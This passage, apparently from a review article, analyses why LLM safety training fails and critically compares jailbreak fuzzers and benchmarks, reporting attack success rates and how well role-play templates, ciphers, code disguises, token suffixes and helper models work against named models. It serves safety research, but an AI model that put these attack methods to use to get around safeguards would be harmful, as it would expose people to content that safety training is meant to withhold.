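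*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) offers a further explanation based on attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes each new one. Successful suffixes have an unusually strong influence on the last few positions before the model chooses the first word of its reply. The paper also tests a defence that weakens this influence.

Models that reason before they answer complicate this account, because their first words usually begin a private chain of thought. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that words of agreement rose to the top of a reasoning model's predictions even when the model went on to refuse. An agreeable first word may just be how such a model starts reasoning.

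The decision whether to refuse still seems to come early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of four open reasoning models, using the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The classifiers predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first word alone was almost useless as a predictor. After a fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely changed the decision.

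When each model was tested with its reasoning switched on and off, 70% to 97% of prompts got the same verdict. Reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This gives some reason to doubt that reasoning lets a model correct a wrong initial judgment. However, the four models are fairly small and open, and commercial models with different safety training may make more use of their reasoning.

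One remedy is to let the model decide early but try to improve that decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and record a decision before it answers. The training's effect then appears around that decision instead of in the opening words of a refusal.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can test some of these explanations by examining a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A common method subtracts the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference is called the refusal direction because removing it from the model's computations makes the model stop refusing.

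Wang and colleagues found that the refusal direction is nearly the same in different languages. Removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages they tested. The models therefore have a working refusal mechanism outside English, but prompts in rare languages often fail to trigger it. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart in the models' hidden states in languages other than English.

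Their measurements support this only in part. On Llama 3.1 8B, a standard score for how well harmful and harmless prompts separate was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Lower separation should mean more compliance, but the model complied with 3.5% of German requests and 83% of Yoruba ones. They explain that harmful prompts in Yoruba form a tight cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is not well separated from the harmless prompts.

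The refusal direction may also combine two signals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction made them refuse without changing whether they treated the instruction as harmful. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, so the model answered requests it still represented as harmful.

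This separation suggests how the two failure modes might appear inside a model. Under competing objectives, the model should register the harm but fail to refuse, while under mismatched generalisation it should fail to register the harm. *HARC* (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and found that the two directions are furthest apart in certain layers. It reports that jailbreaks suppress one direction or the other before the model writes anything, and that different classes of attack fall in different regions when plotted against both. These results roughly fit the theory, though *HARC* was not designed to test it.

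Prefilling fits the first pattern well. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) compared prompts that small open models refused with prompts they answered after a compliant opening. The signal for harm was about as strong in both. Kwon attributes prefilling's effect to a model's general tendency to continue text consistently, which agrees with the claim that pre-training competes with refusal.

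Kwon's results also suggest that "the first few tokens" is too narrow a description. Restoring the harm direction throughout the first half of the reply brought refusals back to 42%, compared with 9% when it was restored only at the very start and 6% when it was restored only in the second half, even at double strength. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn at different points in a reply, and the hidden states there separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the reply went on. The information needed to stop is therefore still present late in the reply, but the model normally continues.

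These attacks may work because refusal depends on very little of what a model has learned. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that pre-training produces a broad representation of moral questions, which survives safety training largely intact. In models such as OLMo, refusal depends on a small feature for harm and makes almost no use of the rest, so a disguise has to hide only that feature. In one model that reasoned about its decision, however, an argument excusing the request could turn a firm refusal into an answer. The reasoning makes that model's decision easier to inspect, but it also makes the model more open to persuasion.

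For each attack, Xu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the successful prompts and of the failed prompts, then measured the distance between the two averages at every layer. For most attacks, the distance was greatest in the final layers. It changed sharply near the output for Best-of-N, PAIR and a cipher attack, but gradually from the middle layers onward for GPTFuzzer and a rare-language attack.

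A difference in the final layers is limited evidence about why an attack works. Those layers prepare the next token, and refusing requires a different token from complying, so some difference is almost inevitable whatever the attack did in earlier layers. The results also don't divide consistently by failure mode, since ciphers and rare languages both rely on mismatched generalisation but produced different patterns.

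### Which families should fade

From the start, the theory was useful for finding new jailbreaks as well as explaining known ones. Wei and colleagues used their two principles to build new attacks, then tried the best ones on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. A combination of several techniques worked on 93% of the requests to GPT-4 and 87% of those to Claude v1.3, better than any role-play prompt they had taken from the internet.

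They also expected that scale alone would not remove competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what developers train a model to do. The method behind GPT-4, for example, rewards safe answers while also keeping the model close to its pre-trained version. Mismatched generalisation could even get worse in larger models, since attackers can use each new skill to disguise harmful requests unless safety training covers it too. They call the solution safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

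For encoding, this implies that attacks should become more effective as models learn to decode and then less effective as safety training catches up. Xu and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Their cipher attack succeeded on 9.5% of requests to GPT-3.5, 42.5% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.5% to o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but fixed disguises almost never worked in the 2026 tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable models, which also suggests that developers can defend against such attacks.

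Token suffixes should become less effective when developers extend safety training beyond the opening words of a response. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, an attack that optimises tokens to get a compliant opening succeeded on 91% to 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and three small open models from 2023 and 2024. It succeeded on 5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to o1-mini, which also dates from 2024, but on 95% of requests to Qwen3-235B, released in 2025. A model's training seems to matter more than its age. Access may also matter, because the attack works best with token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

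Role-play is harder to predict. Individual templates should fade quickly once developers train against them, as Anthropic seems to have done by 2023. The underlying conflict should remain, so a search for new templates should keep finding some that work. GPT-5.2 fits this description in the tests by Hong and colleagues, where most fixed disguises had almost no success but GPTFuzzer reached 42%. On Claude Sonnet 4, however, rewriting requests as code was the most successful attack, at 68%. The theory is consistent with both results, but it could not have been used to predict which model would have which weakness.

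These explanations are hard to test because they depend on what each company included in its safety training, which companies rarely publish. If an encoding attack works, a researcher can say that safety training did not cover it, and if it fails, that training did cover it or that the model could not decode it. Sending a harmless request in the same code can show whether the model can decode it, but not whether safety training covered it. Suffixes are even harder to explain by a single cause, since they promote a compliant opening, as in competing objectives, and also look unlike anything in ordinary safety training, as in mismatched generalisation.

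Wei and colleagues say they could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make that explanation more precise by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers, but describes the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

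## What the developers of fuzzers report

The people who build jailbreak fuzzers usually test them too, and most report getting most models to comply with 80% to 100% of harmful requests. Nearly all of these figures are per-request rates.

### The first fuzzers

Yu and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer on ChatGPT and two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, all from 2023. Before any fuzzing, they sent 100 harmful requests inside each of their 77 human-written templates. On both ChatGPT and Vicuna, the best template worked for 99 of the 100 requests. On ChatGPT, an average of 22 templates worked for each request. Because the human-written templates already worked for almost every request on these two models, high scores there are poor evidence that fuzzing helps.

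Llama 2 was a better test because the human-written templates together had worked on only 54 of the 100 requests, and the best single template on 20. After 50,000 queries, GPTFuzzer's best template worked on 60 requests and its best five together worked on 87. With this many queries, the choice of starting templates hardly mattered. When the fuzzer started only from templates that had failed on every request, its best template worked on 53 and its best five on 93. Yu and colleagues chose the winning templates by their scores on the same 100 requests, so luck probably raised all the fuzzer's figures a little.

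Yu and colleagues tested LLM-Fuzzer only on requests that had resisted all 77 templates. Allowed up to 500 queries per request, the fuzzer succeeded on about 97 of the 100 requests against an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and 90 against Llama 2. It needed an average of 225 and 345 queries per request, respectively, costing five or six cents. These figures are means over five runs, which few other developers provide.

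*Papillon* (2024) describes a fuzzer that starts without any templates. A language model invents a role or a fictional setting to suit each request, and the fuzzer reuses the ones that work. With 100 queries per request, it succeeded on at least 98% of requests to three small open models, 90% to GPT-3.5, 80% to GPT-4 and 58% to Llama 2 7B. For Gemini-Pro, the results table gives 82% and the abstract 74%. The test set probably had 50 requests, since every percentage is an even number.

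On GPT-4, role-play alone succeeded on 34% of the requests. Adding fictional settings raised this to 46%, and adding a mutation that extends templates that had already worked raised it to 80%. Much of the success on GPT-4 therefore seems to come from building on earlier successes. Some of these gains may be noise, though. When the developers raised the limit from 100 queries per request to 150, the success rate on Gemini-Pro fell from 82% to 68%. Extra tries shouldn't make an attack worse, so two runs of this fuzzer can apparently differ by 14 points by chance.

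### Fuzzers from 2025 and 2026

Goel and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested TurboFuzzLLM on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They allowed 4,000 queries for the whole set, an average of 20 per request. The fuzzer jailbroke GPT-4o on 98% of the requests, and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and two small Gemma models from Google on all of them. On an older version of GPT-4, it succeeded on 80% of the requests within the budget and needed about 8,000 queries to succeed on all of them.

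They also removed the five new mutations one at a time and repeated the GPT-4o test. The most useful one takes a change that improved one template and applies it to another. Without it, the success rate fell from 98% to 61%. Removing the mutation that discourages refusals lowered the rate to 69%, while removing either of two others changed it by 5 points or less.

Goel and colleagues tested many more models but left those results out, partly because of "business constraints". They say the omitted results would not change their conclusions. None of the models they reported on is Amazon's.

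*JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) reports the highest average success rate, 99% across nine models ranging from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. The fuzzer had 1,000 queries per model for 100 requests. It succeeded on every request against eight of the models and on 91% against Llama 2.

Gohil suspected that developers had already trained their models against the well-known templates, so he had ChatGPT write new stories on the themes that had worked best, including role-play, and used the stories as seeds. JBFuzz mutates a seed by replacing some of its words with synonyms, which is more than 400 times faster than asking a language model to rewrite it.

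Most of the fuzzer's success seems to have come from the new stories. On the two Gemini models, at least 95% of all attempts succeeded, so a search could improve little. On GPT-3.5, the fuzzer still succeeded on all 100 requests when it picked seeds at random. It also finished sooner when it replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms than when it replaced more. Gohil's tests did not include unaltered stories, so it is unclear whether the synonyms helped.

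JBFuzz used about seven queries per request, but this figure is hard to compare with other fuzzers' averages. The program draws a request at random for each try, including requests it has already broken. Drawing each of 100 requests at least once takes on average

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 tries

or about five per request, even if every try succeeds. Most of the seven queries may therefore come from the way the program picks requests, with little resistance from the models.

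In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested TriageFuzz, the fuzzer that uses a second model to estimate refusals, with much smaller budgets. With 25 queries per HarmBench request, it succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests to six small open models, 94% on GPT-3.5, 84% on GPT-4o and 80.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten queries, the rates on the three commercial models were 68%, 50% and 47.5%. These budgets count only calls to the target, not calls to the two other models an attacker has to run.

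TriageFuzz's success rate rose more slowly on all three models tested when Chen and colleagues made it change random parts of a prompt instead of the parts that seemed to trigger refusals. Replacing the helper model usually changed the rate by only 2 to 4 points, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular helper.

They report that GPTFuzzer succeeded on only 3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same limit of 25 queries. That limit is harsh for GPTFuzzer, which starts with 77 templates and runs out of queries before it can try each one.

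### A test with random edits

*Open, Closed and Broken*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a much simpler experiment. The team used simple random edits to make 100 variants of each of four disallowed requests about weapons. It sent them to three language models and a content filter, all from 2024 or 2025, which it did not name. A language model failed if its answer included certain technical information about the weapon. The filter failed if it labelled a variant harmless.

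Failures per 100 variants:

| Target | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 |
| First open model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second open model | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 |
| Open content filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

A hundred variants give a fair idea of how a model handles one request. Five failures in 100 would be consistent with a true failure rate of roughly 2% to 11%. But four requests are far too few to estimate how a model handles harmful requests in general. The closed model failed on 30% of variants overall, and on only 10% if the fourth request is left out.

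Unit 42 gives no results for the unedited requests, so the closed model might have answered the fourth one without a jailbreak. If so, the 90% would reflect what its developer allows it to answer, and the edits would have made little difference.

The filter's results have a similar problem. Unit 42 says its variants keep the original request's meaning, but random edits can turn a request into nonsense. If that happened often, the filter was right to label some of the variants harmless. This is less of a concern for the language models' failures, because a model had to produce the technical information to count as failing.

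Unit 42 concludes that whether a model is open or closed is a poor guide to its safety. Its test of one closed model and two open ones is too small to establish a general rule, but it shows that an open model can resist the same prompts better than a closed one. Nobody outside the company can check even this, because the article doesn't name the models. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a product that screens prompts and responses and advertises it in the article.

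### Why success rates near 100% are hard to compare

If Unit 42 had counted successes per request, as most fuzzer developers do, all three language models it tested would have had an attack success rate of 100%, because each failed on at least one variant of every request. That includes the open model that resisted about 98% of the variants.

TurboFuzzLLM reports the same effect. Goel and colleagues took the templates that had worked on GPT-4o and tried them, without further fuzzing, on 100 requests from another test set. The best template succeeded on 69% of the requests, the best five together on 92%, and the whole collection on 97%. The 97% figure matters to an attacker who can try every template, but the 69% figure is a better measure of how well a single jailbreak works.

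The main tests also used different requests, budgets and judges:

| Fuzzer | Requests | Queries allowed | Judge | Broken on Llama 2 7B | Broken on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 100 | 50,000 in total | RoBERTa classifier | 87% (best five templates) | not tested |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100 that resisted all seeds | 500 each | RoBERTa classifier | 90% | not tested |
| Papillon | probably 50 | 100 each | classifier and GPT-4 | 58% | not tested |
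| TurboFuzzLLM | 200 | 4,000 in total | fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | not tested | 98% |
| JBFuzz | 100 | 1,000 in total | small classifier | 91% | 100% |
| TriageFuzz | probably 200 | 25 each | fine-tuned Mistral 7B | not tested | 84% |

TriageFuzz has the lowest success rate of the three fuzzers tested on GPT-4o, but it may still be the most efficient. It was limited to 25 queries per request, so it could not use queries left over from easy requests on hard ones, as a fuzzer with a single query limit for all requests can.

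Developers also rerun older attacks for comparison, and their results for the same attack can differ widely. Goel and colleagues found that GPTFuzzer broke every HarmBench request on Gemma 7B, with an average of 13 queries per request. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it broke 36.5% of HarmBench requests on the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B after 25 queries each. The results differ partly because Goel and colleagues had given GPTFuzzer some of their own improvements, such as dropping a request from the search once it was broken. They also used a different judge.

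Results for TAP, which rewrites prompts along several branches, also differ widely. It succeeded on 6% of requests to GPT-3.5 after 100 queries in *Papillon*, and on 58% after only 25 queries in tests by Chen and colleagues. Developers know their own program best and have little reason to tune a rival's with the same care. A new fuzzer's lead over a baseline that varies this much is little evidence that the fuzzer is better.

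In most of these tests, the same judge guided the search and counted the successes, so any false success that ended a search also raised the reported success rate.

*Papillon*'s developers avoided part of this problem by using GPT-3.5 to help guide the search and GPT-4 to evaluate the results. When they guided the search with only a RoBERTa classifier, trained in the same way as LLM-Fuzzer's, the final success rate fell from 80% to 40% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 42% on Gemini-Pro, presumably because the search had often stopped at an answer that the stricter judge then rejected. On Vicuna, the rate fell only from 100% to 94%. Guiding the search with a lenient judge may therefore reduce the success rate most on the models that are hardest to break.

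The targets are also old. The newest one that any of these developers name, DeepSeek-R1, was nearly two years old by late 2026. Even the 2026 tests of TriageFuzz used commercial models from 2024 or earlier. These results are weak evidence about current models, although newer models aren't always harder to break. In Gohil's tests, Llama 2, from 2023, was the most resistant of the nine models, ahead of Llama 3.1.

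### Compliance without a useful answer

A model can comply with a harmful request without giving the attacker anything useful. In an example that Yu and colleagues consider clearly a jailbreak, a model asked about an illegal activity advises the user to gather a skilled team and plan carefully. The model should perhaps have refused, but the advice is too general to help anyone commit a crime.

The RoBERTa classifier and the one in JBFuzz take only the response as input, so they cannot check whether it answers the request. JBFuzz's classifier was also trained on ChatGPT's responses to older templates, but Gohil used it to judge nine models' continuations of new stories. Such a classifier might label a story harmful because of its sinister tone, even if the story contains no real instructions.

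Gohil acknowledges that JBFuzz does not measure how useful the answers are. He also cut responses off at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which leaves little room for detailed instructions. The 99% average is best read as the share of requests for which the model produced something that looked harmful.

*Papillon* comes closer to measuring usefulness. Its second judge rates each response from 1 to 10 for clarity, detail and accuracy as well as harm. The developers found that responses scoring 4 contained harmful material but that some scoring below 7 had little to do with the request, so they set the threshold for success at 8. A threshold of 4 would have given a higher success rate for the same responses.

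StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, gives refusals a score of zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. Its developers found that jailbreaks which get past safety training often make the model's answers worse, and that simpler judges had overstated how well those jailbreaks worked. The rare-language attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested is an extreme case, since nearly all of its apparent successes disappeared under a judge that scored answer quality.

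It is hard to say how much to discount the fuzzers' results. Role-play leaves the request in plain language, so it probably lowers the answer's quality less than a cipher or a rare language does. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models also lose less accuracy when jailbroken. The discount should therefore be largest for the small, older models that make up many of the fuzzers' targets, and smaller for the models that could do the most harm.

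### Cheap jailbreaks, but no ranking

Even if the reported success rates are much too high, these tests leave little doubt that the models they covered could be jailbroken cheaply. Several teams found jailbreaks with different programs and judges, so one faulty judge can't explain all the successes. *Papillon* reports an 80% success rate on GPT-4 even under one of the stricter judges. Gohil puts the cost of a successful jailbreak at about one cent. An attacker doesn't need a sophisticated search either, since Unit 42 got technical information out of all three models it tested with random edits.

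The same results can't be used to rank the attack families. LLM-Fuzzer, TurboFuzzLLM, Papillon and JBFuzz, like GPTFuzzer, rely heavily on role-play and fictional settings in a single message, so their results provide little evidence about the other families. For example, none of them uses attacks that span several turns, which Gohil leaves for future work.

Token suffixes appear in some of the comparisons and look very weak there. GCG, the best-known attack of this kind, succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 in *Papillon* and on at most 3% for any of the six open models that Chen and colleagues tested with 25 queries. But GCG improves its suffix in small steps, normally about 500. *Papillon*'s developers allowed it 100 and name this as a likely reason for its poor results, along with their stricter judge. Stopping the search that early measures how quickly GCG finds a working suffix, and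 it could still succeed much more often with more steps.

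## Side-by-side benchmarks of attack families

Benchmarks compare attack families more fairly than developers' own tests because they run many attacks on the same models and requests. HarmBench (2024) covered 18 attacks and 32 models. Many later studies reuse its harmful requests, but the models it tested are now old. Two benchmarks published in 2026 use newer models. Security Cube (Xu et al.) ran 13 attacks on ten models, and PromptSecurity (Hong et al.) ran 20 attacks on 11.

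### Security Cube

Xu and colleagues used each attack to send HarmBench's 200 requests to every model. The targets range from GPT-3.5 and three small open models to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all released in 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o rated each response for harm from 1 to 10. LlamaGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, also assessed the responses, and computer science students settled disagreements between the two. The benchmark also measures transfer and the effect of defences.

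The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is the average for o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the three most resistant models overall.

| Attack | Method | Mean of ten models | Lowest | Highest | Mean of the three most resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | hides the request in another task | 66.6 | 0 | 91 | 58.3 |
| ActorBreaker | spreads it over several turns | 61.4 | 25 | 79.5 | 37.8 |
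| LLM-Adaptive | adds a template and an optimised suffix | 57.7 | 0 | 99 | 1.7 |
| CodeAttacker | writes it as code | 54.6 | 28 | 80 | 33.7 |
| GPTFuzzer | mutates hand-written templates | 52.2 | 1 | 92.5 | 24.7 |
| PAIR | rewrites it after each refusal | 50.2 | 14 | 80 | 28.3 |
| PAP | adds persuasive arguments | 48.6 | 10 | 75 | 19.5 |
| Flip | reverses the text | 41.5 | 0 | 80.5 | 18.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | builds up a library of strategies | 40.2 | 11.5 | 72 | 16.5 |
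| MultiJail | translates it | 29.7 | 2 | 68.5 | 10.7 |
| CipherChat | puts it in a cipher | 27.4 | 0.5 | 68 | 19.5 |
| DrAttack | splits it up for reassembly | 25.6 | 2.5 | 49.5 | 2.7 |
| Best-of-N | makes random edits | 18.1 | 3.5 | 42.5 | 4.0 |

Some of these means are far from the attack's success rate on any single model. LLM-Adaptive averages 57.7%, but it succeeded on at least 91% of requests to each of six models and at most 5% to each of the other four. GPTFuzzer's results vary almost as much, with 92.5% on GPT-3.5 and 1% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model's age doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPTFuzzer reached 64% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is from the same year as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 23% on the older Llama 3 8B.

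Xu and colleagues measure this unevenness with a concentration index borrowed from economics. If α₁ to αₙ are an attack's success rates on n models, the index is

Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

An attack that worked equally well on m models and never on the rest would score 1/m. ActorBreaker's score of 0.11 therefore corresponds to equal success on about nine models. LLM-Adaptive's 0.16 corresponds to about six, which matches the pattern in its results. The index does not measure how strong an attack is. Best-of-N also scores 0.16, although its mean is only 18.1%.

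The last column is more useful than the overall mean for judging attacks on well-defended models. LLM-Adaptive drops from third place to last there, while ReNeLLM stays first by a wide margin. ActorBreaker and CodeAttacker also remain fairly effective. Three models are a small sample, though, and only two of them resisted GPTFuzzer.

The attacks also had very different numbers of tries. Xu and colleagues ran each one with its developers' recommended settings, except that they capped multi-turn attacks at 20 turns. On Llama 3 8B, CodeAttacker used about 890 tokens on average, PAIR 74,000 and LLM-Adaptive 444,000. CodeAttacker still succeeded on 57.5% of requests to that model, compared with 37% for PAIR, so a ranking by success per token would look quite different from the table.

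ReNeLLM in particular would probably break more requests over a few runs than in a single one. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts with each attack for each of 12 harmful questions and reported the spread of the results for each question, which is zero if all ten prompts had the same outcome. ReNeLLM's spread was above zero on all 12 questions, so for each question some of its prompts worked and others failed. CodeAttacker had mixed results on only two.

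#### A second set of requests

Newer models may have seen HarmBench's requests during training, which would make them look safer than they are. To check this, Xu and colleagues wrote a new set of requests with little overlap and repeated the test on nine of the ten models.

The newer models still resisted better than the older ones, but the ranking of the attacks changed considerably. Averaged over those nine models, ActorBreaker rose from 65% to 76% and took first place from ReNeLLM, which fell from 71% to 63%. AutoDAN-Turbo rose from 43% to 69%, while CodeAttacker fell from 57% to 31% and GPTFuzzer from 51% to 29%.

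The new requests may suit some attacks better than others. Exposure to HarmBench can't explain the falls in success rate, because a model that had learned to refuse HarmBench's requests should be easier to break with unfamiliar ones. Some of the change may also be error. Against Qwen2.5-Max, ReNeLLM and LLM-Adaptive never succeeded with the HarmBench requests, but succeeded with 66% and 74% of the new ones. A change that large looks more like a technical problem in one of the runs than a property of the model. If LLM-Adaptive had scored 74% instead of zero against this model on the HarmBench requests, its overall mean would be about 65%, ahead of ActorBreaker's.

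Other figures in the paper contradict each other. For GPTFuzzer on Qwen2.5-7B with the new requests, the paper gives 30% in one table and 78% in another. For CodeAttacker on Mistral 7B with the HarmBench requests, it gives 73% and 48%. It doesn't explain these differences, so gaps of about ten points in the main table are weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

Xu and colleagues also trained two of the small open models on HarmBench itself. GPTFuzzer's success rate on the HarmBench requests fell from 87.5% to 6% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.5% to 0% on Mistral 7B. ActorBreaker's fell only to 60% and 58%, from just under 80% on both. GPTFuzzer did almost as badly on the new requests, with 0% and 10%, so the two models had not merely memorised the old ones. A fairly small amount of training seems to be enough to stop GPTFuzzer's templates on a small model. Its score may depend largely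 on whether a developer has done that training, which may explain why its results vary so much.

### PromptSecurity

To choose their requests, Hong and colleagues sent 300 candidates from three public sets, including HarmBench, to 29 models with no attack. They kept the 50 that models answered most often, to test defences, and the 50 that models answered least often, to test attacks.

All the attacks send the target a single message at a time, so the benchmark doesn't cover multi-turn attacks. Sixteen of them need only black-box access, and Hong and colleagues ran these on all 11 models. Six of the models were available through commercial services, and five were small open models that the researchers ran themselves. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each response contained potentially harmful content, based on the response alone.

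The next table lists the strongest black-box attack on each model, with success rates in percent.

| Model | No attack | Mean of 16 attacks | Strongest attack | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 4.7 | GPTFuzzer | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 9.2 | DRA | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 11.0 | CodeChameleon | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 38.9 | CodeChameleon | 94 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26 | 46.1 | CodeChameleon | 86 |
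| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 49.2 | DRA | 91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 44.0 | GPTFuzzer | 97 |
| Phi-4 | 18 | 29.5 | GPTFuzzer | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 39.4 | GPTFuzzer | 90 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 52 | 46.4 | GPTFuzzer | 85 |
| Ministral 8B | 55 | 24.8 | GPTFuzzer | 71 |

CodeChameleon encodes the request and puts it inside a programming task. DRA splits the request into disguised pieces that the model has to put back together.

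A low average success rate can hide one serious weakness. On GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer had a 41.8% success rate, while the other 15 attacks averaged only about 2%. A tester who had left GPTFuzzer out would have called the model nearly immune. GPTFuzzer used at most ten queries per request, a small fraction of the number its developers allowed.

It also led by a wide margin on the open models, averaging 84.6% against 56.4% for the next best black-box attack. The exact figures are uncertain, because in three later runs by Hong and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, GPTFuzzer succeeded on every request, compared with 90% in the main test.

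### When a disguise defeats the model

On the five open models, ten of the 16 black-box attacks got fewer harmful answers than the same requests worded plainly. On the six commercial models, three attacks did.

Hong and colleagues call this effect attack suppression. They define it as the share of requests that get a harmful answer when asked plainly but a safe one after the attack. The opposite change, from a safe answer to a harmful one, is induced harmfulness. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

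success with the attack = success without it − suppression + induced harmfulness

An attack can change which requests get harmful answers while barely changing the overall success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 41% without an attack and averaged 39.4% with one. But the average attack changed the verdict on about two requests in five, with 21.8% of all requests going from a harmful answer to a safe one and 20.2% going the other way.

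Attacks that transform the text had a suppression rate of 24.1% on the open models and 4.7% on the commercial ones. For attacks that split up a request or conceal its purpose, the figures were 21.4% and 4.2%. These gaps remained when Hong and colleagues left out any single attack, and under two different judges.

The open models often failed to decode disguised requests, but that is not the only cause of suppression. In the paper's four detailed examples, Ministral 8B returned an empty response twice, Qwen3 8B worked out the hidden word but did not carry out the task, and Phi-4 refused outright. The attack may have made the request to Phi-4 look more suspicious. The persuasion attack uses plain language that needs no decoding, yet it had one of the highest suppression rates on the open models, 27.8%.

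The commercial models were harder to jailbreak than the open ones. When a model answered the plain request safely, the attacks produced a harmful answer about 23% of the time on the commercial models and 33% on the open ones. Measured over all requests, this induced harmfulness was about the same for both groups, 20.4% for the commercial models and 21.2% for the open ones, because the open models gave fewer safe answers that an attack could turn harmful.

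The performance that models lose when jailbroken should matter less as models improve. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 that could reason at length scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

#### Attacks with white-box access

The four remaining attacks in PromptSecurity use a model's internal signals to optimise a prompt, so Hong and colleagues ran them only on the open models. The figures are percentages averaged over the five models.

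| Attack | What it optimises | Success | Induced harmfulness | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFSJ | a set of examples placed before the request | 72.2 | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| AutoDAN | a readable prompt | 60.9 | 33.7 | 8.9 |
| COLD | a paraphrase of the request | 27.8 | 12.3 | 20.5 |
| GCG | a token suffix | 8.2 | 3.8 | 31.7 |

IFSJ was the strongest of the 20 attacks on four of the five models. But white-box access did not guarantee success, since GPTFuzzer had a higher average than any of the four white-box attacks.

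Plain requests succeeded more than four times as often as requests with a GCG suffix, so adding the suffix mostly stopped the models from giving harmful answers they would otherwise have given. The settings may explain this. Hong and colleagues ran GCG for its usual 500 steps but set the batch size to 1. GCG normally compares hundreds of candidate suffixes per step, so if this setting means it tried only one, the search was very narrow.

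Token suffixes do much better in Security Cube, where LLM-Adaptive succeeded on more than 90% of requests to similar small models. That attack also uses a hand-written template, so the suffix explains only part of its success. The two results differ too much to support a general estimate of how well optimised suffixes work.

### Why PromptSecurity gives no ranking of families

Hong and colleagues conclude that their results do not support a stable ranking of attack families. When they group similar attacks and compare the averages, a group's lead can depend on a single attack.

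With defences in place, attacks that transform the text led on the commercial models by 2.3 percentage points, but trailed by 1.7 points when CodeChameleon was excluded. On the open models, attacks that use another language model to search or rewrite led by 3.9 points, but trailed by 2.0 points without GPTFuzzer.

The same thing happens in their results without defences. Text transformation averages 31.2% on the commercial models, ahead of the other main groups, but it includes both CodeChameleon at 56.3% and a translation attack at 9.0%. Without CodeChameleon, the average falls to 24.9%, behind attacks that split or conceal the request. A family average therefore depends mostly on which attacks the researchers included.

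#### The choice of helper model

Many attacks use a second language model as a helper to write or rewrite their prompts. Hong and colleagues tested how much the choice of helper matters for ABJ, an attack that turns a harmful request into a character profile for the target to analyse. They kept Qwen3 8B as the target and changed only the helper. The success rate was 61% with Vicuna 13B, 44% with GPT-4o mini, 42% with GPT-5.2 and 27% when Qwen3 8B wrote the prompts itself.

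The best helper for writing attack prompts was Vicuna, an old model with little training to refuse. GPT-5.2 refused to write 14% of the prompts and GPT-4o mini refused 12%, and each refusal counted as a failed attack. Refusals explain only part of the gap, because the prompts these two models did write succeeded about half the time, still less often than Vicuna's.

Which requests succeeded also depended on the helper. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 had almost the same success rate but only 18 successes in common. At least one of the four helpers succeeded on 88% of the requests. Some of the increase over a single helper comes from having four tries, but the result suggests that a test with one helper can miss many requests that an attacker could break by switching to another.

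#### Three verdicts on the same answers

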